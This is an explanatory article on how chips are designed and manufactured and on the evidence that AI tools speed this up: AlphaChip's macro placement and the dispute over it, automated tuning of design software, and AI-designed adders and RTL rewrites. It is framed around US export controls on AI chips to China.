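# Does AI speed up chip design and manufacturing, and what does that mean for chip export controls?

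## How a chip is designed and made

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train or run AI models. According to Tech Briefs' *CES 2026*, Nvidia's Rubin, one of the newest, has 336 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up a digital circuit. That is too many to draw by hand, so engineers describe the chip in code, software turns the code into a layout, and a factory prints the layout onto silicon. Over the past decade, companies and researchers have applied machine learning to most of these steps.

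The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Some people argue that selling them would help China build better chips of its own, because the AI used in chip design and manufacturing runs on such chips. Whether they are right depends on how much AI helps, how much computing power it needs and what holds China's chip industry back.

### From specification to tape-out

The design steps overlap, and engineers often go back a step, so the times below are rough.

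| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and architecture | Intended uses, power and cost limits | A plan of the chip's blocks | Architects at the chip designer | Months |
| RTL | The plan | Code describing the circuit | Design engineers | Months, alongside verification |
| Verification | The code and a trusted model of correct behaviour | Bug reports, then code that passes | Verification engineers | About half of project time |
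| Synthesis | The code, timing targets, a library of small circuits | A netlist (gates and their connections) | Engineers running design software | Hours to days per run, many runs |
| Macro placement and routing | The netlist | A physical layout | Physical design engineers | Months of repeated runs |
| Final checks and tape-out | The layout and the factory's rules | A file for the factory | The chip designer or a partner | Weeks |
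| Masks | The file | A set of patterned plates | The factory or a mask maker | Weeks |
| Fabrication | Blank wafers and masks | Wafers full of chips | The factory | Three months or more |
| Testing and packaging | Wafers and memory chips | Packaged chips | The factory or a packaging firm | Weeks |

A specification sets out what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. Architects turn it into a plan of arithmetic units, memories and the links between them. In June 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom announced Jalapeño, a chip for running language models. OpenAI (2026) started the design from its plans for future models and the software that serves them, and balanced computing, memory and networking so that less data has to move.

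Design engineers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuit does in each clock cycle. Most of it is in Verilog or its extension, SystemVerilog.

Verification means checking, before manufacture, that the design does what the specification requires. Engineers write a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated copy of the circuit and compares the results with a trusted model. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, give an example from a processor that their company's AI agent designed. In simulation, the third value that the processor stored was wrong and went to the wrong place. Recordings of the circuit's signals showed that this happened because the processor, after jumping to another part of the program, still ran an instruction that it had already fetched and should have discarded. That processor measures only 70 micrometres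 on a side, and for large chips the signal recordings can fill hundreds of gigabytes.

A chip can fail even when each of its blocks passes its own tests. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) describes a course in which students take a chip all the way to the factory. The teachers also load the design onto an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits, and run real software on it. The paper reports that this step exposed the limits of simulation.

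Next, synthesis software translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Engineers then place the macros, which are large blocks such as memories. Software fits the small gates around the macros and routes the wires through many layers of metal. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that this stage also needs timing targets and data about the factory's process, and that one out-of-date file can ruin the result.

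Every signal has to arrive within its clock cycle. If a long wire makes one late, engineers move blocks, swap in stronger gates or go back and change the RTL. They judge the layout by its power, performance and area (PPA). These goals conflict, since a faster circuit usually draws more power or takes up more room. A larger chip costs more because fewer fit on a wafer.

In the final checks, the designer compares the layout with the factory's rules on widths and spacings, confirms that the wiring matches the netlist, and tests the timing once more. The designer then sends the finished file to the factory, a step called tape-out.

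### From masks to working chips

A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market for lithography machines, explains that light in these machines picks up the mask's pattern, and optics shrink it onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The machine then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy. Other machines etch the pattern into the material below and fire ions into parts of it to tune how well those parts conduct electricity. The whole sequence takes thousands of steps and more than three months, according to ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*.

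Factories print circuit patterns with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light or, for the finest patterns, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. At the 7 nm node (a generation of manufacturing technology), one EUV exposure can replace three or four rounds of DUV, according to Works in Progress. Newer nodes still take longer to make. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that chips spend about three months in the factory for TSMC's 5 nm process and well over that for 3 nm. Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years* gives four to six months for fabrication and packaging together.

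A wafer has room for about 70 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but impurities spoil some of them, according to GamesBeat's *Welcome to the house that built Vera Rubin*. Technicians test the chips, cut the wafer apart and mount the working chips in packages. An AI chip's package also holds stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply it with data.

The designer then tests the first packaged chips in its own laboratory. If they need no correction, a complex chip may enter production in 9 to 12 months, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced full production of Rubin in January 2026, about three years after work on it began, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's 'Revolutionary' Rubin AI Chips Enter Full Production Well Ahead of Schedule*. Rubin had taped out in 2025. That July, six months after the announcement,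 Nvidia was still testing complete racks for an autumn launch.

### What a leading-edge design costs

Krishna and colleagues estimate that a new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. Their company, Verkor, builds an AI agent to do this work, so it benefits if the usual process looks slow and expensive. But Tom's Hardware gives a similar typical time for a custom chip designed from scratch, one and a half to two years. Jalapeño took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which OpenAI believes is a record for an advanced high-performance chip. OpenAI partly credits its own models. Broadcom also reuses circuits from earlier chips, which probably helped.

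The consultancy IBS estimated that a fairly large 2 nm chip costs $725 million to design, including $314 million for software and $154 million for verification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Excluding software, the estimate is about $411 million, close to Verkor's number. But IBS assumed a company with no earlier designs to draw on, as TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* notes, and established chipmakers have plenty. Semiconductor Engineering also doubted an older IBS estimate of $542 million for a 5 nm chip, because at that price only two or three would be in production. So $400 million looks more like the cost of designing an ambitious chip from scratch than a typical design cost.

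Nvidia's largest projects take far more work. The company counts 15,000 engineer-years for the six-chip system that includes Rubin, along with its racks, according to Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, a transcript of Huang's keynote. That would be about 5,000 people working for three years.

Verification takes a large part of any such budget, but estimates vary because they measure different things:

- Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people by Siemens and Wilson Research Group, puts it at roughly half of project time.
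- Krishna and colleagues cite estimates of more than half of total spending.
- *Verification and Validation (V&V)-in-the-Loop for RISC-V Design* (2026) gives 60 to 70% of effort or more.
- The IBS figures imply only 21% of the total, or 37% with software left out.
- In the 2022 edition of the survey, as SemiWiki reports, projects had as many verification engineers as design engineers, and the design engineers spent about half their time on verification too. That works out at three quarters of the two groups' hours.

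Half is a reasonable working figure.

Errors still get through all this checking. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, 5% of respondents working on chips other than FPGAs reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. The figure was 24% in 2022 and about 30% historically, according to Harry Foster of Siemens in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

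The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The organisers changed how they recruit participants in 2024, so only the last two figures are directly comparable. The latest figure is based on 320 people, and 5% of 320 is 16. Many of the 320 work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. A product can also succeed after its first version fails. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four re-spins, or corrected versions.

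Schirrmeister also said that 70% of re-spins in the 2024 survey came from design errors linked to changes in the specification. Other faults are harder to catch. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes chips that fail once firmware, power and real workloads interact, even though every block passed its tests and the software started correctly in emulation.

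### Why a late error is expensive

Early on, an engineer who finds a bug edits a few lines of RTL and runs the tests again. Once a layout exists, the same edit can require redoing synthesis, placement, routing and timing work, and it may introduce more bugs. Krishna and colleagues call a last-minute RTL change the most expensive and painful part of human chip design.

To fix a flaw after tape-out, the designer also has to buy new masks. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) cites an estimate of more than $30 million for a set at 2 nm. If only the wiring changes, the designer can reuse some of the old masks, but the factory still has to process new wafers. The delay can do more harm than the expense. Huang says that Nvidia has to advance the state of the art every year, and on that schedule a six-month re-spin would set it back half a generation. A chipmaker can sometimes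 use software to work around a fault in chips it has already sold, but it cannot rewire them.

### Who does what

Four kinds of company share the work. Chip designers such as Nvidia own the design and sell the product, but most have no factory. Some hire other companies to help with the design. For Jalapeño, OpenAI designed the architecture, Broadcom handled the silicon implementation, and Celestica contributed boards and racks.

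Designers depend on electronic design automation (EDA) software, mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. According to Huang, Synopsys leads in logic design and ready-made circuit blocks, while Cadence leads in physical layout, emulation and verification.

The factories, or fabs, belong mostly to other companies. TSMC of Taiwan is the largest maker of advanced logic chips, ahead of Intel and Samsung, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. Nvidia bought $23.3 billion of TSMC's output in 2025, according to Culpium's analysis. Few companies can afford to compete, because a 2 nm fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month costs about $28 billion, TechSpot reports.

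Fabs in turn buy their machines from specialists. ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography systems, which cost more than $150 million each, according to Evertiq's *Zooming in on the machine that prints microchips* (2025). A country can therefore have excellent chip designers and still be unable to make their chips.

### Speed, quality and quantity

AI might shorten the time a design takes, improve the quality of the design, or increase the number of working chips that a factory produces. A gain in one does not necessarily bring a gain in the others.

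An AI agent that writes tests overnight could bring tape-out forward by weeks. Manufacturing the wafers would still take months, and the fab might not have capacity for them. Culpium reports that large allotments of TSMC's 2 nm capacity are nearly sold out for two years.

A better layout improves a chip's power, performance and area (PPA). If a chip does the same work on less power, a data centre with a fixed electricity supply can do more computing. Every copy of the chip has that benefit, even if the design took as long as before.

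The number of working chips a fab makes depends on how many wafers it can process and on its yield, the share of chips that work. Yield falls as chips get larger or defects become more common. Suppose a wafer holds 70 chips and 49 of them work. If engineers raise that to 56, the fab makes a seventh more working chips with the same machines and design.

The computing power that a country's fabs add in a year is roughly the number of working chips they make times the performance of each, so gains from better designs and higher output multiply. Faster design adds to the total only if it brings a better chip into production sooner and a fab has the capacity to make it.

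## Placing the blocks of a chip with reinforcement learning

In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could place a chip's macros in hours, at least as well as human engineers. Google later named the system AlphaChip and has used it for several generations of its AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Researchers outside Google have since tested it on public designs, where older methods usually did better.

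### Why placement is hard

Engineers divide a large chip into blocks and lay out each one separately. A block can contain several hundred macros and millions of small gates, called standard cells, according to *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for placement software. An engineer or a program has to position every macro so that none overlap and the cells and wires still fit well.

During placement there are no wires to measure yet, so the software estimates their length. Markov (2024), in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, explains the usual estimate, half-perimeter wirelength. For each set of points that need connecting, the software finds the smallest rectangle that contains them all and adds its width to its height. Points at (1, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 5) need a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, so their estimate is 7. The software then adds up the estimates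 for all the sets to get the total for the layout.

Nobody can try every layout. If 100 macros can each go in any of 1,000 positions, there are up to 10^300 combinations, and moving one macro changes the best positions for the others. Checking a layout properly is also slow. In *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026), taking one layout of a test circuit through all the remaining design steps took 3.7 hours on average, while estimating the wirelength took less than 36 seconds.

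### How AlphaChip works

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually comes to prefer the actions that led to high scores. It works as follows:

1. The software divides the block's area into a grid. It also groups the standard cells into clusters, because there are too many to handle one by one.
2. It represents the circuit as a graph, in which the macros and clusters are nodes and the connections between them are edges. A neural network converts this graph into a list of numbers for each macro, which reflect its size and what it connects to.
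3. A second network takes one macro at a time and gives each available grid cell a probability. The program picks a cell, puts the macro at its centre and moves on to the next macro.
4. After the last macro, a simpler method places the clusters. It treats connections as springs that pull clusters together, and pushes overlapping ones apart.
5. The program calculates a proxy cost, a quick estimate of how bad the layout is. The reward is minus this cost. Until this point the program has received no reward at all.
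6. Training adjusts the networks so that choices that led to better rewards become more likely. Then the program starts again with an empty grid.

*Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Songhori and colleagues, 2021) later replaced the springs in step 4 with DREAMPlace, a placement program that runs on graphics processors (GPUs).

Engineers can pre-train the networks, which means training them on other blocks before using them on the block that needs placing. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google pre-trained AlphaChip for 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks for the *Nature* results. It also reports that on Ariane, an open-source processor, a network without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the result that a pre-trained one produced in six.

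### The proxy cost

The cost has three parts:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Wirelength is the average half-perimeter estimate, divided by the width plus the height of the block. Density measures how full the fullest 10% of grid cells are. Congestion estimates the demand for wiring space in the worst 5% of cells. Lower is better for all three.

Suppose layout A has a wirelength of 0.12, a density of 0.80 and a congestion of 0.84. Its cost is 0.12 + 0.40 + 0.42 = 0.94, so the reward is −0.94. Layout B packs the macros more tightly, which reduces wirelength to 0.10 but raises density to 0.90 and congestion to 0.92. Its cost is 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.46 = 1.01, so the program would learn to prefer A.

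The weights can decide whether A or B wins. With both weights at 0.01 instead of 0.5, A scores 0.136 and B scores 0.118, so B wins with the lower score. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues found in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) that the *Nature* paper gives 0.01 for both weights, while Google's released code used 1.0 for density and 0.5 for congestion. Google engineers advised them to use 0.5 for both.

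None of the three parts measures power or timing. The hope is that a layout with short, uncrowded wires will do well on both.

### Simulated annealing

The main alternative to reinforcement learning in this dispute is simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s. It starts with a complete layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros or shifting one. It keeps every change that improves the layout's score. It also keeps some that worsen it, because a search that accepts only improvements soon gets stuck in a layout that no single change can improve.

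A number called the temperature controls how often the search accepts a worse layout. The chance is e^(−increase in cost / temperature). At a temperature of 0.1, a change that adds 0.1 to the cost has a 37% chance of being accepted. At 0.01, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. The temperature falls during the search, so the search explores widely at first and later settles on a layout.

Annealing needs no training and can minimise the same proxy cost as AlphaChip, so the two can be compared directly. Markov notes that annealing works well for up to about 100,000 movable components and becomes slow beyond that, but a block has only hundreds of macros.

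### The dispute from 2021 to 2024

Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, who have since founded the chip-design company Ricursive, led the work on AlphaChip at Google. They and their co-authors claimed in *Nature* that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts at least comparable to human ones in power, performance and area. They reported results for five TPU blocks and said that AlphaChip also beat simulated annealing and RePlAce, an academic placement program. Markov objects that the six-hour figure excludes pre-training, and that the paper does not describe the human designers or how much effort they put in.

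A second group at Google, with outside co-authors including Markov, then wrote "Stronger Baselines", a study that gave annealing two more kinds of move and a better starting layout. By Markov's account, the improved annealing usually beat AlphaChip in less time, and on 17 public circuits AlphaChip's wirelength was about 20% longer than with older methods. Google did not approve the study for publication. Goldie and colleagues say that an internal committee found in 2022 that the study's conclusions were unsupported, and that they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing.

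Google released code for its method in January 2022, and Cheng and colleagues published their first assessment of it in 2023. They compared it with annealing on three processor designs, each in a 45 nm and a 12 nm version. Annealing produced shorter final wires in five of the six cases, while Google's code had better total timing in four. Human experts did better than Google's code on the two larger designs. Annealing also reached a lower proxy cost than Google's code on all 17 public circuits used in "Stronger Baselines", which supports that study's main finding.

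Markov drew on both studies in a critique that he posted in 2023 and published in Communications of the ACM in November 2024. He concluded that the *Nature* paper had not improved on existing methods and that nobody could reproduce it from its description. He also repeated allegations of fraud from a former Google researcher's lawsuit. Goldie and colleagues deny the allegations and cite a court declaration stating that the researcher had admitted to having no evidence.

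*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 and investigated. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum by the original authors. An editor had told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". When the addendum came out, Google also released a checkpoint, a copy of AlphaChip's networks already trained on 20 TPU blocks.

In their November 2024 reply, Goldie and colleagues argued that Cheng and colleagues had tested a severely weakened version of AlphaChip. It had no pre-training, and it used 8 GPUs instead of the 16 in the *Nature* work and 26 programs to generate practice layouts instead of Google's 512. Goldie and colleagues also said that the training runs whose records they could see had stopped early or gone wrong, and that the test designs used old process nodes, whereas Google works at 7 nm and below, where wiring becomes congested at lower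 densities.

These objections were reasonable, especially the one about pre-training, since learning from earlier blocks is AlphaChip's main selling point. Everyone in the argument also had something at stake. Goldie and Mirhoseini created AlphaChip. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and Cheng and Kahng had helped create RePlAce.

### The updated assessment

Cheng and colleagues repeated their tests to address most of these points. A journal of the engineering society IEEE accepted the new version of their paper in December 2025.

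| | *Nature* paper | 2023 assessment | Updated assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Programs generating practice layouts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's checkpoint, and their own |
| Process node | Below 7 nm | 45 and 12 nm | 7 nm designs added |

They also doubled the number of training iterations from 200 to 400, and retried failed runs before counting them as failures. They used only eight GPUs, Nvidia V100s from 2017, because Google's researchers had recommended an eight-GPU setup in a 2022 paper. They found that using more than 256 practice programs added little speed.

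For each layout, commercial software placed the cells, routed the wires and measured the power, performance and area of the result. Timing is given as slack, the time to spare when a signal arrives. Negative slack means that the signal is late, and total negative slack adds up the lateness of all the late paths. These are Cheng and colleagues' results for a 7 nm version of BlackParrot, a four-core processor:

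| Method | Routed wire (m) | Power (mW) | Total negative slack (ns) | Placement time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 11.4 | 1,609 | −2,044 | 56 |
| AlphaChip, from Google's checkpoint | 8.9 | 1,569 | −1,449 | 58 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 | 1,547 | −425 | 10 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 6.1 | 1,540 | −240 | 0.65 |
| Human expert | 6.5 | 1,536 | −357 | Not given |

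Pre-training clearly helped here, but AlphaChip still came last, even though only AlphaChip used the eight GPUs and 576 processor threads. Annealing ran on 80 threads and no GPU.

Results on other designs were closer. On a 7 nm version of MemPool, which has 324 macros, AlphaChip had a better total negative slack (−629 ns) than annealing (−941 ns), although one of AlphaChip's two versions failed to train. The human expert (−193 ns) and Cadence's placer (−225 ns) did much better than either. Across all nine test cases, AlphaChip beat annealing on this measure more than half the time.

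Goldie and colleagues had objected to tests on old nodes, so the tests on Google's own public 7 nm version of Ariane are especially relevant. Cheng and colleagues joined four copies into a design with 532 macros. AlphaChip failed to train on this design from scratch but succeeded after 189 hours when it started from the pre-trained checkpoint, which is good evidence that pre-training makes larger designs possible. Simulated annealing took 10 hours, and its estimated wirelength was 12% shorter than AlphaChip's. Cadence's placer took about five minutes, and its wirelength was 22% shorter than AlphaChip's.

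AlphaChip's results also vary from run to run. Nine runs from scratch on another 7 nm version of Ariane averaged −160 ns of total negative slack, with a standard deviation of 88 ns. Ten annealing runs averaged −94 ns, with a standard deviation of 33 ns. A single layout is therefore weak evidence of how well either method works, and the *Nature* comparison covered only five blocks. Average power was almost the same for both methods, at 505 and 504 mW.

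The update also weakened one of the earlier criticisms. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues found that Google's code produced wires 7 to 10% shorter when it was first given a rough layout from commercial software, and Markov emphasized this result. With the newer code, providing that layout made little difference.

The results leave some room for doubt, because AlphaChip still had half the GPUs and half the practice programs of the original work, and most of the 7 nm designs use an academic model of a 7 nm process that no factory runs. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that AlphaChip's developers recommend pre-training it on the user's own blocks. Cheng and colleagues tried this with altered copies of their test designs and got worse results than with Google's checkpoint. A company with hundreds of real blocks might do better, but the gaps on BlackParrot are so large that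 more computing power alone seems unlikely to close them.

### AlphaChip in Google's own chips

Google's strongest evidence for AlphaChip is that it manufactures chips with AlphaChip's layouts. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip laid out 10 blocks in the TPU v5e, which taped out in August 2020, 15 in the v5p a year later and 25 in Trillium in October 2022. It also laid out seven blocks in Google's Axion server processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) reports that AlphaChip's wirelength advantage over the company's engineers grew with each TPU generation, and that the chip designer MediaTek has extended the method for its own products.

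Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind test from May 2020. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing who or what had made them. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1. The rest were ties. Human experts came second overall. AlphaChip's wins over the commercial placers conflict with Cheng and colleagues' results for Cadence's placer. TPU blocks may suit AlphaChip better than the public designs do. Markov suspects that TPU blocks are less tightly packed than most commercial blocks.

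Outsiders can run the released code and checkpoint on public designs, but they cannot repeat the blind test because Google keeps the TPU blocks secret and the software licences forbid publishing such comparisons. Google also has not published how much of each chip the AlphaChip blocks make up, or how much faster or more efficient they made the chip. Google and DeepMind did not provide any benchmarks of AlphaChip's performance when Communications of the ACM asked for them.

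Markov suggests that Google may use AlphaChip on blocks that do not limit the chip's speed, since companies often use their own products even when better ones exist. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and its engineers took a long time to trust the system. The rising number of blocks placed with AlphaChip suggests that those engineers found it useful, but it does not show whether a well-tuned annealing program would have worked as well.

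### Finding a better target

In the BlackParrot test, the human expert's layout had a worse proxy cost than AlphaChip's (1.19 against 0.91), but it had shorter wires, lower power and a quarter of the total negative slack. An AI system that optimised the proxy cost perfectly could therefore still produce a mediocre chip.

Cheng and colleagues checked this on 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the layouts in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation between proxy cost and final wire length was 0.40, compared with 0.32 for power and only 0.09 for total negative slack. Goldie and colleagues had responded to a similar finding in 2023 by pointing out that language models are also trained on a noisy target. They also objected that the earlier test left out layouts with a high proxy cost, as the new test does.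 The proxy may therefore be good at ruling out poor layouts but bad at choosing among decent ones.

Chen and Han looked for a quick measure that predicts timing. They made 20 layouts for each of ten circuits, ran all 200 through the full design process and compared early estimates with the final results. Wirelength had an average rank correlation of −0.03 with the worst slack, so it was useless for predicting timing. Estimates made after global routing, a rough plan of where the wires will go, had a correlation of 0.86 and took 12 minutes per layout.

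They then trained a neural network on 5,000 layouts to predict those estimates, and used its predictions to guide DREAMPlace. On five circuits not used in training, this improved the worst slack by 22% and total negative slack by 51%, compared with a standard open-source placer. Three of the five are close relatives of training circuits. On the other two, the gains were 15% and 38%. Re²MaP, a recent placer without machine learning, achieved gains of 11% and 39% across all five, so learning accounts for only part of the improvement. All the circuits use an old 45 nm library.

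The early estimate can be a poor guide even to final wirelength. *EGGPlacer* (2026) compares four versions of one AI placer, and those with a shorter estimated wirelength between macros tended to end up with longer wires (a rank correlation of −0.47). The estimate became more useful once it included the standard cells. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) describes a placer that uses a language model to analyze how data flows through the circuit. Among layouts that met the manufacturing rules, those from this placer had the best timing on all eight test designs. Its lead was smaller on designs where macros covered less than a third of the area, since later steps could make up for a mediocre initial placement.

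*See it to Place it* (2026) defends the use of wirelength, arguing that long wires cause delay and use power, that timing also depends on many later steps, and that many public test designs lack the data needed to measure timing. This explains why researchers use wirelength, but a company that designs real chips has the data to measure timing.

Another approach is to learn the reward from experts' layouts. Engineers find it hard to write down what makes a layout good, but they have plenty of finished ones. In *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026), Chen, Xue and colleagues at Nanjing University and Huawei collected 50 expert-assisted layouts of each of two designs. They split each layout into steps, as if the expert had placed one macro at a time. Then they trained a reward model, a network that scores possible positions, to give the expert's choices high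 scores. This model replaced wirelength as the reward for a placer much like AlphaChip.

They tried two ways to train the reward model. One compared the expert's position with a random alternative at each step. It ranked the expert's choice first almost every time on the two training designs, but only 9% of the time on an unfamiliar design, no better than chance. The other learned from the whole series of steps. It scored 77 to 78% on the training designs and 38% on the unfamiliar one, compared with 14% for a wirelength reward on that same design.

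On one training design, the second version's final wires were 12% longer than the expert's, compared with 28% for a similar placer that used wirelength as its reward. On seven unfamiliar designs, its wires were on average 8% shorter than those of two other reinforcement-learning placers, though one of the two had better worst-case slack overall. By Chen and colleagues' own figures, the placer has come closer to the experts but remains behind them, although they describe the results as comparable to an expert's. They did not compare it with experts on the unfamiliar designs.

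### What better placement is worth

Chips made from different competent layouts differ fairly little in speed and power use. In Cheng and colleagues' 12 nm version of MemPool, the slowest signal missed its deadline by 17.1% of a clock cycle in AlphaChip's layout, 18.6% in annealing's and 14.9% in the human expert's. If each chip were slowed just enough to work, the expert's would run about 2% faster than AlphaChip's. It would also use about 6% less power at the target speed. Gains of this size are worth having in a chip used in large numbers in data centres, but they are much smaller than the usual improvement from one chip generation to the next.

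Reinforcement learning can therefore produce layouts that a leading chip designer is willing to manufacture, and it may save that designer's engineers weeks of work. According to Cheng and colleagues, nobody outside Google had published a successful reproduction of the *Nature* results by November 2025. On their public designs, conventional software usually did better with far less computing, and Cadence's placer never needed much more than an hour. Newer methods that learn from timing estimates or expert layouts look more promising, but their published tests do not yet include a leading-edge chip.

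## Improving circuits and tool settings by automated search

Besides placing the macros, engineers choose the settings of their design software and the structure of each circuit. AI can search for improvements to both. A program makes a change, runs the design software, measures the result and uses that result to pick the next change.

### Tuning the design software

Synthesis, placement and routing programs have hundreds of settings. For example, an engineer can ask for a faster clock than the chip needs, leave more space between cells, or limit the use of transistors that switch quickly but leak current. The settings interact, so engineers cannot simply tune them one at a time. Twenty settings with five values each give about 95 trillion combinations, and a single run can take hours or days.

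In 2020, Synopsys introduced DSO.ai, a program that searches these settings. Cadence followed with Cerebrus in 2021. Both start many runs in parallel, compare the timing, power and area of the results, and choose new settings to try. AMD, a Synopsys customer, describes DSO.ai's method as reinforcement learning that trains during the design process, with input from the engineer.

The companies keep the details of their algorithms secret, but a program can choose its next trial by Bayesian optimisation, a method common in academic work. The program fits a statistical model to the finished runs. For each untried combination of settings, the model predicts a result and estimates how far off the prediction could be. Suppose the lowest-power layout so far uses 100 mW. The model predicts 99 mW, give or take 1, for combination A, which resembles earlier trials, and 102 mW, give or take 5, for the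 unfamiliar combination B. One common rule subtracts twice the uncertainty from the prediction, which gives 97 for A and 92 for B, so the program tries B. If B uses 104 mW, the model then predicts higher power for similar settings, and the program probably goes back to A.

Customers have reported these gains in the vendors' announcements, Cadence's from July 2021 and Synopsys's from February 2023:

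| Customer | Program | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | DSO.ai | 15% less cell area and a 5% smaller chip |
| STMicroelectronics | DSO.ai | Exploring design options became more than three times as productive |
| Samsung | Cerebrus | Over 8% less power in some critical blocks, in days instead of months |
| Renesas | Cerebrus | More than 10% better performance |

Synopsys also announced that customers had used DSO.ai in 100 commercial tape-outs. That is good evidence that the program is useful, since companies rarely risk a tape-out on software they do not trust. The percentages are weaker evidence, because vendors choose which customers to quote and the announcements do not describe a control, such as a second team with the same time and computing power but no AI.

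Trying many settings helps even if the program learns nothing. If random changes to the settings make power use vary with a standard deviation of 2%, the best of 100 random runs will use about 5% less power than the average run. To show that the learning itself helps, a vendor would have to compare its program with a control, such as a random search of the same size.

### Searching for better adders

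Besides changing tool settings, which leaves the RTL unchanged, a program can search for a better circuit to do the same job. Nvidia did this for adders with PrefixRL, which Roy and colleagues described in 2021.

An adder has to deal with carries. In binary, a position produces a carry if both of its digits are 1, and passes on a carry from the position below if exactly one of them is 1. A small cell can combine this information for two neighbouring groups of positions:

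- The combined group produces a carry if the upper group produces one, or if the lower group produces one and the upper group passes it on.
- The combined group passes on an incoming carry only if both groups do.

The designer can combine the groups in many orders and still get the right sum. A simple chain for 64-digit numbers needs only 63 cells, but a carry may have to go through all 63 in turn. One well-known tree takes six steps, but it needs 192 cells, and some of them drive so many others that they become slow. A huge number of other circuits lie between these two, and counting cells and steps does not reliably show which is best.

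PrefixRL starts with a working adder. A neural network chooses a cell to add or remove, and a simple program repairs the rest so that the circuit still adds correctly. Synthesis software then calculates the new circuit's area and delay. The reward is the reduction in a weighted sum of the two. Changing the weights produces adders with different trade-offs between size and speed.

Nvidia reported in 2022 that its best AI-designed 64-bit adder took up 25% less area than one from a leading commercial tool, at the same speed. Training the AI to design adders of this size took more than 32,000 GPU-hours, and each GPU was paired with 256 ordinary processors that ran the synthesis. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which came out that year, contain nearly 13,000 copies of circuits designed by AI.

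Even if each copy had 10,000 transistors, which is generous for an adder, all the copies together would make up less than 0.2% of Hopper's 80 billion transistors. Nvidia has not published how much the adders improved the whole chip.

### Language models that rewrite circuits

PrefixRL can only rearrange one kind of circuit, while a language model can edit any RTL. It can change number formats, remove duplicate logic or move work from one clock cycle to another. It can also make mistakes, so the design software has to check every change.

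Google DeepMind applied automated search to circuit design with AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues presented in May 2025. AlphaEvolve keeps a collection of programs, uses Google's Gemini models to edit them, scores the results automatically and makes further edits to the best ones. Google gave it the Verilog code for an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix unit. It found a small rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly and included the change in an upcoming chip.

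A circuit can have unnecessary bits. Suppose it adds up eight products of 8-bit numbers. Each product is at most 255 × 255 = 65,025, so the total is at most 520,200, which fits in 19 bits. If an engineer allowed 24 bits to be safe, five can be removed without changing any result.

The saving in the finished TPU was probably close to zero, because Novikov and colleagues report that the synthesis software had found the same improvement independently. The experiment showed that a language model could make a correct change to a production circuit, but not that it could beat the existing tools.

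OpenAI has since reported much larger gains in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (18 November 2026), a post that describes the changes to Jalapeño as expert-level. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) gives a detailed account in *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026). The models read the RTL and propose changes to its arithmetic, control logic and data paths. They then use Synopsys tools to check that the circuit still does the same job and to measure its power, performance and area.

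The check has to be strict, because ordinary testing covers only a tiny part of what a circuit can do. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take almost 600 years. Engineers therefore use equivalence checkers, programs that prove mathematically that two circuits always give the same output. Such checking suits AI well, because a model can propose hundreds of bad ideas with little harm if software reliably rejects them.

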